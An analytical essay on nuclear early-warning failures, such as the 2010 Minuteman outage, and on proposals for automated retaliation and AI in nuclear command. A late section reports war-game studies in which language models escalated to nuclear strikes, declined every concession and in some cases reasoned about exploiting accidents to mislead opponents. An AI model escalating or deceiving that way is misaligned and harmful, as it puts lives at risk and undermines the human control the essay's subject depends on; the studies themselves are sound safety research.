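
In the early hours of 23 October 2010, officers at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming could still reach their superiors but had lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, each carrying a nuclear warhead. The missiles had stopped reporting properly to the underground crews who controlled them. VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong*, which draws on Air Force emails and telephone transcripts, quotes a lieutenant who told a support centre that "we… have no idea what's happening right now". The outage lasted about 45 minutes and affected one-ninth of the country's land-based missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010).

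### What the crews could and could not do

The squadron's five launch control centres normally look after ten missiles each and send them electronic queries about their condition. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that these queries got out of step and blocked one another, like 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. The crews lost contact because the line was carrying too much traffic. Cronk (2010), in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*, quotes an Air Force spokesman who blamed one control centre for transmitting in the wrong time slot. Early accounts such as Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) mentioned a power failure, but the Air Force said there had been none.

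The launch crews' equipment showed error messages and "launch facility down" warnings. The crews could not check on the missiles, fire them from underground or cancel a launch command that somebody else might have sent. Intrusion alarms also went offline, according to the American Security Project. A control aircraft could have launched the missiles on the president's order, but the Air Force had not activated that backup because the country was not on high alert.

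The worry was that someone had tampered with the missiles. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone suspected a nuclear attack, which would have been very unlikely to cut off one squadron and spare its neighbours. The base's two other squadrons, with 100 missiles between them, kept working normally, as did the 300 missiles in Montana and North Dakota.

### How the Air Force ruled out sabotage

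John Noonan, a former launch officer at the base, had lost contact with a single missile "maybe three or four times" in 300 shifts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ex-Missileer*. Fifty such faults in one night would be practically impossible if they were independent, so they must have had a common cause, and sabotage was one possibility.

The crews isolated the problem and moved control of all 50 missiles to one centre. All the centres soon rejoined the network except one, which technicians kept offline for study. Security teams with cameras went to every silo to check for break-ins, but this took several hours, too long to help anyone making a decision during the outage.

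Investigators eventually found a loose circuit card in one of the base's computers. A maintenance worker had installed it about ten hours before the failure, and either vibration or careless fitting had opened a gap of a sixteenth of an inch. The Air Force had briefly lost contact with a whole squadron twice before, in June and August 1998, the first time while workers were installing new cards.

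The maintenance record was good evidence of a fault. If technicians changed such a card once a year (an invented figure), a saboteur who struck at random would have had about a 1 in 900 chance of striking in the ten hours after a change, whereas a badly fitted card would be quite likely to fail then. The record is much weaker evidence against a saboteur who was also the maintenance worker, or who had tampered with the card beforehand. Nobody has published any evidence of either.

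### Blair and the Air Force

In Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?*, former launch officer Bruce Blair argued that the outage had disabled a safeguard against unauthorised launch. The missiles would wait about half an hour for a crew to cancel an illicit command, but the crews were cut off for longer than that. Blair called this a remote, worst-case scenario and acknowledged that a launch would also have required secret codes. Still, he thought most commentators were wrong to focus instead on whether the country could still have fought a nuclear war.

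The Air Force said that the missiles could not have launched accidentally and that the squadron's wartime capability "was never significantly affected". A Pentagon spokesman told the Associated Press (2010) that the outage was "not a significant disruption". The Federation of American Scientists' *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs* similarly argued that the United States keeps bombers and submarines as well as missiles so that it can still deter an attack if it loses some of one kind.

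That convincingly answers Noonan, who saw a serious reliability problem, but not Blair, who worried about a deliberate launch that the crews could not stop. The Air Force said that backup systems for safety and control had kept working, but it did not say publicly whether any of them could have cancelled a command. Knowing that would settle the disagreement.

President Obama ordered a wider investigation into whether hackers could interfere with the missiles. The resulting report, "Red Domino", was still classified when *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S* (Borja, 2020) examined the security of the missile force. Blair wrote in Gulf News' *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked* that officials involved had told him of deficiencies, including one that could have let an intruder disable missiles for days or weeks. Robert Morris, who co-wrote the report,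 told VICE News that "everything came back clean". Blair and Morris disagreed about what an intruder could have done, but neither claimed that an intruder had caused the outage.

### Fault, interference or nuclear attack

When SAC's lines went dead in 1961, its officers considered two explanations, an attack and an equipment failure. Sabotage was possible then too, but James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in War on the Rocks that during the Cold War an enemy could generally attack command and warning systems only with nuclear weapons. Precise conventional missiles, anti-satellite weapons and cyber intrusions have changed that. A headquarters that loses a satellite today has to consider a third explanation, deliberate interference short of nuclear attack.

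Let $f$, $i$ and $n$ be the chances that a fault, limited interference and a nuclear attack will silence the satellite on a given day. If it does go silent, the probability that a nuclear attack is the cause is

$$P(\text{nuclear attack}\mid\text{silence})=\frac{n}{f+i+n}$$

The table uses the invented figures for the headquarters with one relay, where a fault occurs on 1 day in 1,000. It adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of interference on a calm day and a 1 in 20 chance on a day of conventional war.

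| Situation | Fault | Limited interference | Nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 98% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Conventional war, interference left out | 53% | not considered | 47% |
| Conventional war, interference included | 2% | 96% | 2% |

A program that included only faults and nuclear attacks as explanations would put the chance of nuclear attack during the war at nearly even. Adding the third explanation reduces it to about 2%. Leaving it out would be the same kind of mistake as leaving out the sun in the imagined 1967 program.

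But interference might also be the first step of a nuclear attack. If one in ten cases of interference were, the chance that a nuclear attack was under way or about to start would rise from 2% to about 11%. To interpret the silence, the headquarters has to judge the enemy's intentions, which sensors can't measure.

People can also be too quick to suspect interference. Claims that hackers caused the Swedish radar failure of 2015 and the Greek radio failure of January 2026 proved unfounded. Retaliating against a supposed intruder would be a much smaller mistake than launching missiles, but in a crisis it could start the conflict people feared.

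### A flare and a dead satellite

In Barrett's 2016 RAND scenario of the Russian satellite and the orbital debris, the events before the collision matter as much as the collision itself. Low oil and gas prices have left Russia short of money for its warning system. One of its northern radars begins to fail some of its reliability tests. A month later, Russia loses its only geostationary warning satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, and it cannot launch a replacement for at least a year. The flares and the debris come two months after that. The satellite involved, which follows a long, looping orbit, is then the only one in a position to see the American missile fields.

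The operators must then tell their leaders something. The table lists what each remaining source could add.

| Source | What it could add | Weakness in this scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Other warning satellites | A second look at the missile fields | None is in the right part of its orbit |
| Geostationary satellite | A different viewing angle, which helps to separate sunlight from rocket exhaust | Already lost |
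| Northern radar | Tracks of approaching missiles, or an empty sky | Comes later, and the radar is unreliable |
| Detonation sensors | Proof that a weapon has exploded | Nothing to detect until the missiles land |
| Tracking of objects in orbit | Signs of another spacecraft near the dead satellite | Cannot rule out debris too small to track |
| A call to Washington | An explanation, such as a gas fire | An attacker would also deny everything |

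The radar is the best of these. As an invented example, suppose that the operators think an attack is as likely as not, and the radar then shows nothing. If the radar would detect 99 in 100 real attacks, the probability of an attack falls to 1%, but if it would detect only 70 in 100, the probability is still 23%. The failed reliability tests therefore matter most when the radar shows nothing, because they make that result weaker evidence that there is no attack.

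In Barrett's model, a crisis makes this worse in two ways. Leaders are readier to believe an alarm, and they have to consider more alarms. In calm times, a false alarm leads to a launch only if it starts at a middle level of seriousness, officers promote it to a high level and leaders choose to fire. In a crisis, a minor alarm also counts if nobody can explain it before the leaders have to decide. The number of dangerous false alarms a year is then

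$$r_{\text{crisis}}=r_{\text{middle}}+r_{\text{minor}}\times P(T>d)$$

where $T$ is the time needed to explain a minor alarm and $d$ is the time available. Suppose that there are 100 minor alarms a year, that ten minutes are available, and that an explanation takes two minutes on average, with the times following an exponential distribution. Fewer than one alarm a year would outlast the deadline. If the loss of a satellite raised the average to five minutes, 13 or 14 would. A missing sensor can do harm without raising a single false alarm, because it slows down the work of dismissing the others.

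A collision within minutes of a suspicious flare would be very unlikely, so the scenario is more useful as an illustration than as a forecast. But Russia did run short of warning satellites. Barrett counted eight or nine in highly elliptical orbits, plus a geostationary one, at the peak between 1987 and 1996. For part of 2014 and 2015 Russia had none working, and in November 2015 it had one.

### Satellites with two jobs

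Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, gives a more general reason why losing a satellite might mislead. Many command and warning systems are dual-use, meaning they support both nuclear and conventional forces. For instance, a satellite that watches for nuclear missiles can also detect conventional ones and help defenders shoot them down. An enemy in a conventional war would have a good reason to disable the satellite, but doing so would also deprive its owner of part of its nuclear warning.

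Acton describes three ways this could lead to nuclear war. In the first, familiar from Press's work on vulnerable command systems, a state that fears for its nuclear forces may use them before it loses them. In the second, "misinterpreted warning", a state mistakes a conventional strike on its command system for preparation for a nuclear one. In the third, the "damage-limitation window", a state worries that it will soon lose the systems it needs to limit the damage from a nuclear attack, and acts while it still has them.

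Defense One's *Nuclear Command-and-Control Satellites Should Be Off Limits* (2021) notes that operators periodically move satellites in high orbits to improve their performance. During a war, a routine move that took one spacecraft close to a nuclear command satellite could be mistaken for the start of an attack.

Acton's argument is mostly about hypothetical wars, but there is some recent evidence. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar near Armavir, and in June 2025 they hit Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons, which counts against the view that any attack on such systems is likely to start a nuclear war. It is weaker evidence against the risk of misinterpreted warning, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russian officers had little reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear strike. An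 American attack on the same radar would have been much harder to interpret.

### Proposed remedies

Acton's preferred remedy is more redundancy. He warned in 2018 that, under the plans of the time, the United States would come to rely on six satellites to detect a nuclear attack and four to communicate with its nuclear forces. *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) opens with General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, asking how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if he spread nuclear command across 400 of them. With so many, the loss of one would mean very little, and operators could treat the loss as a fault until they learned more.

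Many of the 400 satellites could fail together, because radiation from one nuclear explosion in space could damage many of those in low orbits. SpaceNews reports that the same study recommended hardening the satellites against this radiation. The study appeared amid concern that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use in space. Acton (2024) argues in *Space Nukes Are Bad* that part of the danger is that Washington knows Moscow might use such a weapon. The weapon would also make interference harder to distinguish from nuclear attack, since a nuclear explosion could disable the satellites even when no missile was heading for a city. If the 400 satellites also carried conventional military traffic, an enemy would have more reason to attack them.

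The United States has also tried deterrence, and in its 2018 nuclear policy the Trump administration threatened a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on command and warning systems. Carnegie Endowment (2018) called such a response "utterly disproportionate" and the threat therefore not credible. The threat also adds danger when the cause of lost communications is uncertain, because a leader who mistook a fault for an attack would already have promised to consider using nuclear weapons.

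Another proposal is to create keep-out zones around satellites in high orbits. If every state agreed to stay outside them, a routine move would no longer look like an attack, and an approach would be a real warning. The Carnegie Endowment's *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) includes the zones among nine measures for the United States, Russia and China. The United States and Russia already had a channel for exchanging notifications, but the United States and China would first have had to create one. The zones would not prevent jamming, cyber intrusions or attacks on ground stations.

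To reduce the risk that Russia mistakes a flare for a launch, Barrett suggests that the United States could let Russia put launch sensors on or near American missile silos, or reopen talks on a joint warning centre. A sensor beside the silo could immediately distinguish a launch from a gas fire, if Russian officers trusted it and its line was working. Barrett also suggests keeping American submarines in waters that Russian satellites can watch, but accepts that this might make the submarines easier to find and attack.

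Blair wanted both countries to take their missiles off alert, so that no alarm or intrusion could lead to a quick launch. One way would be to fit every missile with the safety devices that crews already use during maintenance. Borja points out that someone would then have to go to each silo and remove them before a launch. That delay would give a president more time to find out why a satellite had stopped transmitting, but an attack could destroy the missiles before they were ready to launch.

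Better diagnosis would help at any alert level. Some writers want to use AI to detect faulty sensors, and the fail-safe reviews that the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for in September 2026 could cover such tools. However, new equipment may make diagnosis harder. The 2010 fault was fixed by pushing a card back into its slot, but Andrew Futter, who studies cyber threats to nuclear weapons, told VICE News that modernisation could leave command centres with staff who do not understand how their systems work.

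## Proposals to automate retaliation and the debate over AI since 2019

In August 2019 the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States build its own automatic retaliation system. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons could leave a president too little time to recognise an attack and order a response.

### Six minutes to decide

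Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States, and missiles cut that to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at about five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and take roundabout routes, so radars might miss them. An enemy could first use such missiles to destroy command posts and communications, which might leave the president dead or unable to reach the forces when the main attack came.

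They considered three other remedies. The United States could make its forces better able to absorb a first strike, for instance by moving land-based missiles on roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place its own missiles near its adversaries, who would then have equally little time to respond and might agree to arms control. They saw serious drawbacks in all three and offered AI as a fourth option. They didn't insist on it, and said their main concern was that current plans ignored the shrinking time to respond.

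In their design, the president would choose responses to various attacks in advance. The system would then detect an attack, select the approved response that fitted it, and direct the forces to carry it out. Despite the name, this differs greatly from Perimeter, which waits for nuclear explosions and a loss of communications. The American system would act on its own assessment of an incoming attack, so it could fire before anything had exploded and while the president could still be reached.

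*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summed up the proposal as giving AI control of the launch button. That is a little unfair, since a president would have chosen the responses. But the machine would still judge whether an attack was under way, which was the judgement that mattered in every false alarm from 1961 to 1983.

Five years later, the two writers described the idea in more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. A new president would work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and show the president which of these responses best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy,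 hoping to deter an attack.

To prevent mistakes, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each step, and a person would intervene if they disagreed. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three algorithms falsely reports an attack in 1 of every 1,000 harmless events. If their mistakes are independent, all three will report the same false attack once in a billion events. But if 1 harmless event in 10,000 produces sensor data that closely resemble an attack, as sunlight on clouds did in 1983, all three could be wrong together 100,000 times as often, because different designs do little about a fault in the data they share. Calling in a person when the algorithms disagree would also use up the time that the system was meant to save.

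Lowther and McGiffin also point out that none of the roughly three dozen accidents with American nuclear weapons since 1950 caused a nuclear explosion, and they credit redundant safety features. Those features only had to prevent accidental explosions. An automatic launch system has to prevent a mistaken launch and also guarantee retaliation for a real attack. Each extra check against a mistaken launch makes retaliation less certain.

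The president's choices, like the instructions in a British prime minister's letter to submarine captains, would also have to fit a war that nobody had foreseen. A captain can notice that the letter does not suit the situation, but in automatic mode the system would carry out whichever response came closest to fitting it.

### Submarines and missing examples

Luke O'Brien, a weapons analyst and army reservist, argued in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that the new weapons had changed very little. He pointed out that the Avangard, a Russian hypersonic glider, is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long flight, so it would give leaders more warning. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, could threaten ports but not inland targets such as those in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington had already been a real danger for decades.

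He also briefly mentioned the strongest reply, which is that some American missile submarines are always at sea. Yarynich defended Perimeter by arguing that a leader who can retaliate later does not need to fire on a doubtful warning. Submarines already give an American president that assurance without any automatic launch. The argument about lost minutes applies mainly to land-based missiles and bombers on the ground.

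Submarines don't solve the problem of decapitation, because somebody still has to send them an order. O'Brien suggested mobile command posts, duplicate communications, or sealed letters like Britain's. He also wanted the next presidential aircraft to be able to refuel in flight, which would keep the president safe and in contact for several more hours. Each measure leaves the decision with a person and gives that person longer to make it.

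O'Brien also objected that the system's data would be unreliable. An enemy would try to feed the sensors misleading information before a war and attack the satellites and communication links once fighting began, so the system would begin to lose its inputs. Lowther and McGiffin had used the board game Go to illustrate how machines learn. O'Brien replied that a Go program always has the correct positions of the pieces, while a warning system under attack would have no sure way to confirm what it was "seeing". He asked how a system made tolerant enough to ignore lost data would do better than the people it replaced.

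Lowther and McGiffin accepted part of the point about learning. A program can play millions of games of Go, but nuclear conflict offers "no iterative learning process". In their later article they noted that the existing warning system collects abundant data, which could train algorithms for narrow tasks such as recognising the heat of a rising missile. Engineers have recorded many missile launches, but no nuclear-armed state has ever suffered a nuclear attack. Software can therefore learn a good deal about whether something is a missile but very little about whether it is an attack. The Norwegian rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995, for example, was a real rocket but not an attack.

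The lack of attacks also limits testing. Suppose a system dismisses 10,000 harmless events in a row. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If 500 such events occurred each year (an invented figure), the system could start a nuclear war by mistake about once every seven years. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that future events will resemble the ones in the test. No such calculation is possible for missed attacks, because there are no real attacks to test the system on. Engineers can simulate attacks, but the simulations reflect only what their designers expect an attack to look like.

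### Four jobs for AI

"AI in nuclear command" covers at least four jobs with very different risks, but people often argue about it in public as if it were a single proposal.

| Job | What AI would do | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faulty sensors | Spot readings that suggest a broken instrument | Proposed |
| Combining warning data | Sort missiles from harmless objects and link reports from several sources | Some automation in use; AI tools in development |
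| Advising on a response | Suggest targets or options | Used in conventional war; proposed for nuclear war |
| Ordering a response | Launch under instructions given in advance | Proposed; contrary to stated US policy |

Agahi (2026) gives the clearest account of the first two in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. American warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and human operators interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software assesses whether an object is likely to be a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced plans for a tool that would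 combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

US Strategic Command, which now controls the country's nuclear forces, already uses AI in some form. According to Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, its commander told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. The quoted statement is no more specific about the data, which could be anything from maintenance records to missile warnings.

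Practice is changing fastest in the use of AI to advise decision-makers. Agahi writes that the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the 2026 war against Iran, which greatly shortened the process. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that such tools, already used in Ukraine and Iran, will shape how leaders judge threats and weigh options in a nuclear crisis even if they are not connected to missiles. Kimball worries more specifically that algorithms might give a president a list of targets to choose from during a nuclear war. Lowther and McGiffin's system would do something similar in manual mode.

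### Fewer false alarms, or fewer independent judges

The best argument for AI in a warning centre is that a machine could have checked for the mundane causes of many past alarms. In 1980 a program that compared NORAD's outgoing messages with its sensor data would have found the mismatch at once. In 1967 a program that received reports from solar observatories could have suggested solar activity as the cause before anyone suspected the Soviets. Agahi describes software that would compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of known missiles. It might well have rejected the 1983 alarm, which was caused by sunlight on clouds. Other software could monitor each instrument for readings that suggest a malfunction.

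Quicker explanations would also help. In the example based on Barrett's model, cutting the average time needed to explain an alarm from five minutes to two eliminated nearly all the alarms still unexplained at the deadline. A tool that only helped officers explain alarms faster could therefore prevent most of the dangerous cases, without any role in deciding how to respond.

Combining data can also reveal real dangers. O'Brien, who opposed automatic launch, gives the example of the Aleksandrovsk, a Soviet cargo ship. In 1962 American intelligence photographed it loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis. During the crisis, American commanders planned to bomb and invade the island without knowing that the ship had probably delivered nuclear warheads there.

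The main objection is that an officer who sees only a line reading "attack: 97%" cannot check the software's conclusion, as an officer who examines the satellite and radar data can. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the software mistakes 1 harmless event in 1,000 for an attack, and that an officer with the raw data would wrongly agree in 1 of every 100 such cases. Together they make one mistake in 100,000 events. If the officer instead accepts nine out of ten of the software's results without checking, the rate rises to about 1 in 1,100, so having a human in the loop adds almost no protection.

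Kimball calls this danger automation bias, the tendency of people under stress to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement. Agahi cites the strike of 28 February 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, as a recent example of relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. Assessing a missile warning is a different task from choosing a target. A warning centre would usually have more than one kind of sensor to consult, but much less time.

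Some precautions can reduce the danger while preserving the benefit. An officer could record a judgement from the raw data before seeing the software's result, and the raw data could arrive by a separate route, as they did at SAC after 1980. The software could also be required to display a reason that someone can check, such as "this sensor has reported the same value for an hour", instead of a probability. These precautions would take perhaps a minute or two, a delay that a country with submarines safely at sea can accept.

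Kimball proposes keeping warning algorithms physically disconnected from missile launch equipment. This would stop a software error from firing a missile directly, but it would not stop a president who believed a false report from ordering a launch by telephone.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, choose or recommend actions in a nuclear crisis. In the most discussed test, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

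On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither could see the other's choice for that turn. They picked their actions from 30 verbal descriptions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each description had a number hidden from the models. Payne set four nuclear thresholds on this scale and counted how often each model reached them.

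| Threshold | Lowest step that counts | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration | 100% of games | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use | One nuclear strike on a military target | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat | Targeting major cities and demanding surrender | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic war | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres | 0% | 7% | 14% |

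Payne reports that tactical use occurred in 95% of games. He gives the same figure for games in which both sides signalled, and both can be right, since 20 out of 21 is 95%. Two of the steps above the first nuclear strike are only threats, so a model that threatened cities without having used a nuclear weapon would seem to count as tactical use. Payne mentions only three threats of that kind, so the effect on the figure is probably small.

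Strategic war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a rule that randomly made some nuclear actions more severe raised its lesser choices to the maximum. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

#### The effect of deadlines

Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, whoever was ahead won. GPT-5.2 changed the most. Without a deadline, it lost every game against the other models and crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games. With a deadline, it crossed that threshold in every game and won 75% of its games. Claude went from winning all its games against other models to winning a third.

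Payne concludes that a model which seems restrained may become dangerous under time pressure. That may be right, but the scenarios with deadlines also had much more alarming stories, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the two. In one scenario, the briefing said that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another briefing told the leaders that defeat meant the end of their regime and that they had to consider all options. A better test would run the same story with and without a time limit.

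The rules also favoured escalation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and enough territory won the game. Nuclear combat destroyed forces, but the published scoring rules include no penalty for civilian deaths. The models were not shown the formula, but they were shown who gained ground after each turn. It is hard to tell how much of their aggression resulted from these rules.

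#### A test without a score

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and at the company Scale AI. They gave eight models 151 written scenarios, varied which country the model was advising, and asked every version five times, producing about 380,000 answers. The escalation scenarios offered five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, though some threatened it in more than 20% of answers.

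The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one counts answers and the other counts games. An average game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 choices. If a model chose nuclear use in 1.9% of its answers, the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found, and the choices were independent, then the share of games with at least one nuclear strike would be

$$1-(1-0.019)^{31}\approx 0.45$$

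So a low rate for one question could still produce nuclear use in 45% of games. The scoring, the stories, the back-and-forth between opponents, or the different models could explain the remaining gap between 45% and 95%.

The inconsistency is probably the more important finding for anyone considering such models as advisers. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of that difference may reflect real doctrine, and they had no human answers for comparison.

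Neither study tested a warning system, which has to use instrument readings that may be wrong or missing to judge whether there is an attack at all. The models read a written briefing that described the crisis and only had to choose a response. Software that recognises missile exhaust also differs greatly from a chatbot, and engineers would measure it by its false alarms and missed launches. Payne's accident rule comes closest to the problem of ambiguous signals. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, and the opponent could not tell it from a deliberate attack. Accidents happened in 86% of games, and some models' reasoning included the idea of exploiting the confusion.

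The studies show that a model's advice can change with the framing of a question, and even when the question is identical. A model that passed its tests in calm conditions might therefore give quite different advice in a crisis.

### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear use, according to Jensen and colleagues. Israel and North Korea are the exceptions. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements, and small differences in their wording matter.

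| Who and when | Wording | What it appears to cover |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Warning, advice and launch |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
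| US Congress, defence act for 2025 | AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use | Launch |
| United States, May 2026 | Keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing presidential decisions on nuclear use | Warning, advice and launch |
| Russia, 2026 (machine translation) | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |

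These promises differ in whether they would rule out Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode. The American statement of May 2026 would, because no person would take part in carrying out the response. The act of Congress probably would too, although the passage quoted states a policy rather than an outright ban. The sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on might not, because a supporter could argue that the president had made the decision months earlier by choosing a response and switching the system on.

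None of the statements in the table defines what human involvement in "informing" a decision requires, so an officer who only reads out a computer's assessment would count as involved. In 2012 the Pentagon defined a weapon with a human in the loop as one that needs an operator to select and authorise particular targets, but that definition does not specify how much of a missile warning a person must check. The statements also do not cover cases where the leader is dead or out of contact, when a state would be most tempted to let a machine act.

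Russia's position is the least clear. In December 2024 it called human control over weapons with AI an important constraint, but opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. That is a fair complaint, though it also suits a government that wants to avoid a binding rule. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) said it was interested in discussing military AI in "relevant international fora". Its 2026 promise of a "decisive role" for human judgement is vague enough to fit Khalin's claim that Perimeter can run automatically, since leaders would first have to activate it.

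China wrote in November 2025 that people must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons must be under human control. India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. Pakistan has supported the principle and urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse it.

In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. The United States and China discussed AI later in the year but do not seem to have settled the matter, since in November Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) still called for agreements to turn the broad principle into working safeguards. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly had similarly urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ensuring that command systems with AI would not start a decision on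 nuclear use by themselves.

### What a fail-safe review could check

A government can examine its own systems without an agreement with anyone else. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold regular, independent fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. It thinks three assumptions behind earlier safety work may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. It adds that developers of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

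A review would be most useful if it tested the whole system, including the people. Reviewers could cut the feed from one sensor and see whether the software reported missing data or an attack. They could show officers a confident but false assessment during an exercise and count how many checked it against the radar. They could also cut the power, because the Bomb Alarm System's two false red signals in 1965 came from a condition nobody seems to have tested in advance.

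Independent review would be difficult to arrange because the reviewers would need access to some of the most secret equipment a state owns, and the officials granting it would often be responsible for any faults. In 1980 the Air Force, Congress and its auditors all examined NORAD's false alarms, and NORAD got new safeguards within months, but the examination came after bomber crews had twice started their engines.

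## When should an irreversible decision be automated?

The Perimeter calculation weighed a needless launch against a lost chance to retaliate. A more general version applies equally to a president, an officer in a bunker or a computer program. Let $p$ be the probability that an attack is under way. Let $H$ be the harm of launching on a false alarm, and $B$ the benefit, in a real attack, of launching now instead of holding fire and retaliating later. On average, launching does more good than harm only if

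$$pB>(1-p)H,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{H}{H+B}$$

If a mistaken launch would do a thousand times as much harm as a prompt launch would do good, the probability of an attack has to exceed 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%, for launching to do more good than harm on average. The table uses Bayes' rule to show how strong the evidence must be to reach that threshold. As in the invented headquarters, the chance of an attack before considering the evidence is 1 in 100,000 on a calm day and 1 in 1,000 in a crisis.

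| $H$ compared with $B$ | Probability of attack needed | Likelihood ratio needed, calm | Likelihood ratio needed, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 times | 91% | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% | 100 million | 1 million |
| 1 million times | 99.9999% | 100 billion | 1 billion |

Few signals are that strong. Total silence on three independent lines had a likelihood ratio of 900 million, enough to meet the 1,000-to-1 standard. But allowing for a shared fault that occurs once in 2,700 years cut the probability of an attack to 90%, well below the standard.

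The values of $H$ and $B$ are partly moral judgements. A leader who expects no forces to survive, and who thinks an unanswered attack is as bad as a needless nuclear war, would set them equal and launch if the probability of attack were above 50%. If he thought retaliation would only add to the dead, $B$ would be zero or less and no probability would justify a launch.

### What a prompt launch gains

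$B$ is the value of the retaliation that a country would lose by waiting, which may be much less than the value of retaliating at all. Suppose a country could fire 1,000 warheads immediately, or 600 after absorbing an attack. $B$ is the value of the other 400, which may be small if 600 could already destroy the enemy's main bases and cities. Submarines that can stay hidden and fire later reduce $B$ further.

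*Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014) reports that in the 1990s, Pentagon investigators found that hackers could have taken over the main radio site for sending launch orders to Trident submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its rules so that crews would not immediately carry out a launch order that arrived unexpectedly. The Air Force's missile crews got no such rule, because they might lose their missiles if they delayed during a surprise attack.

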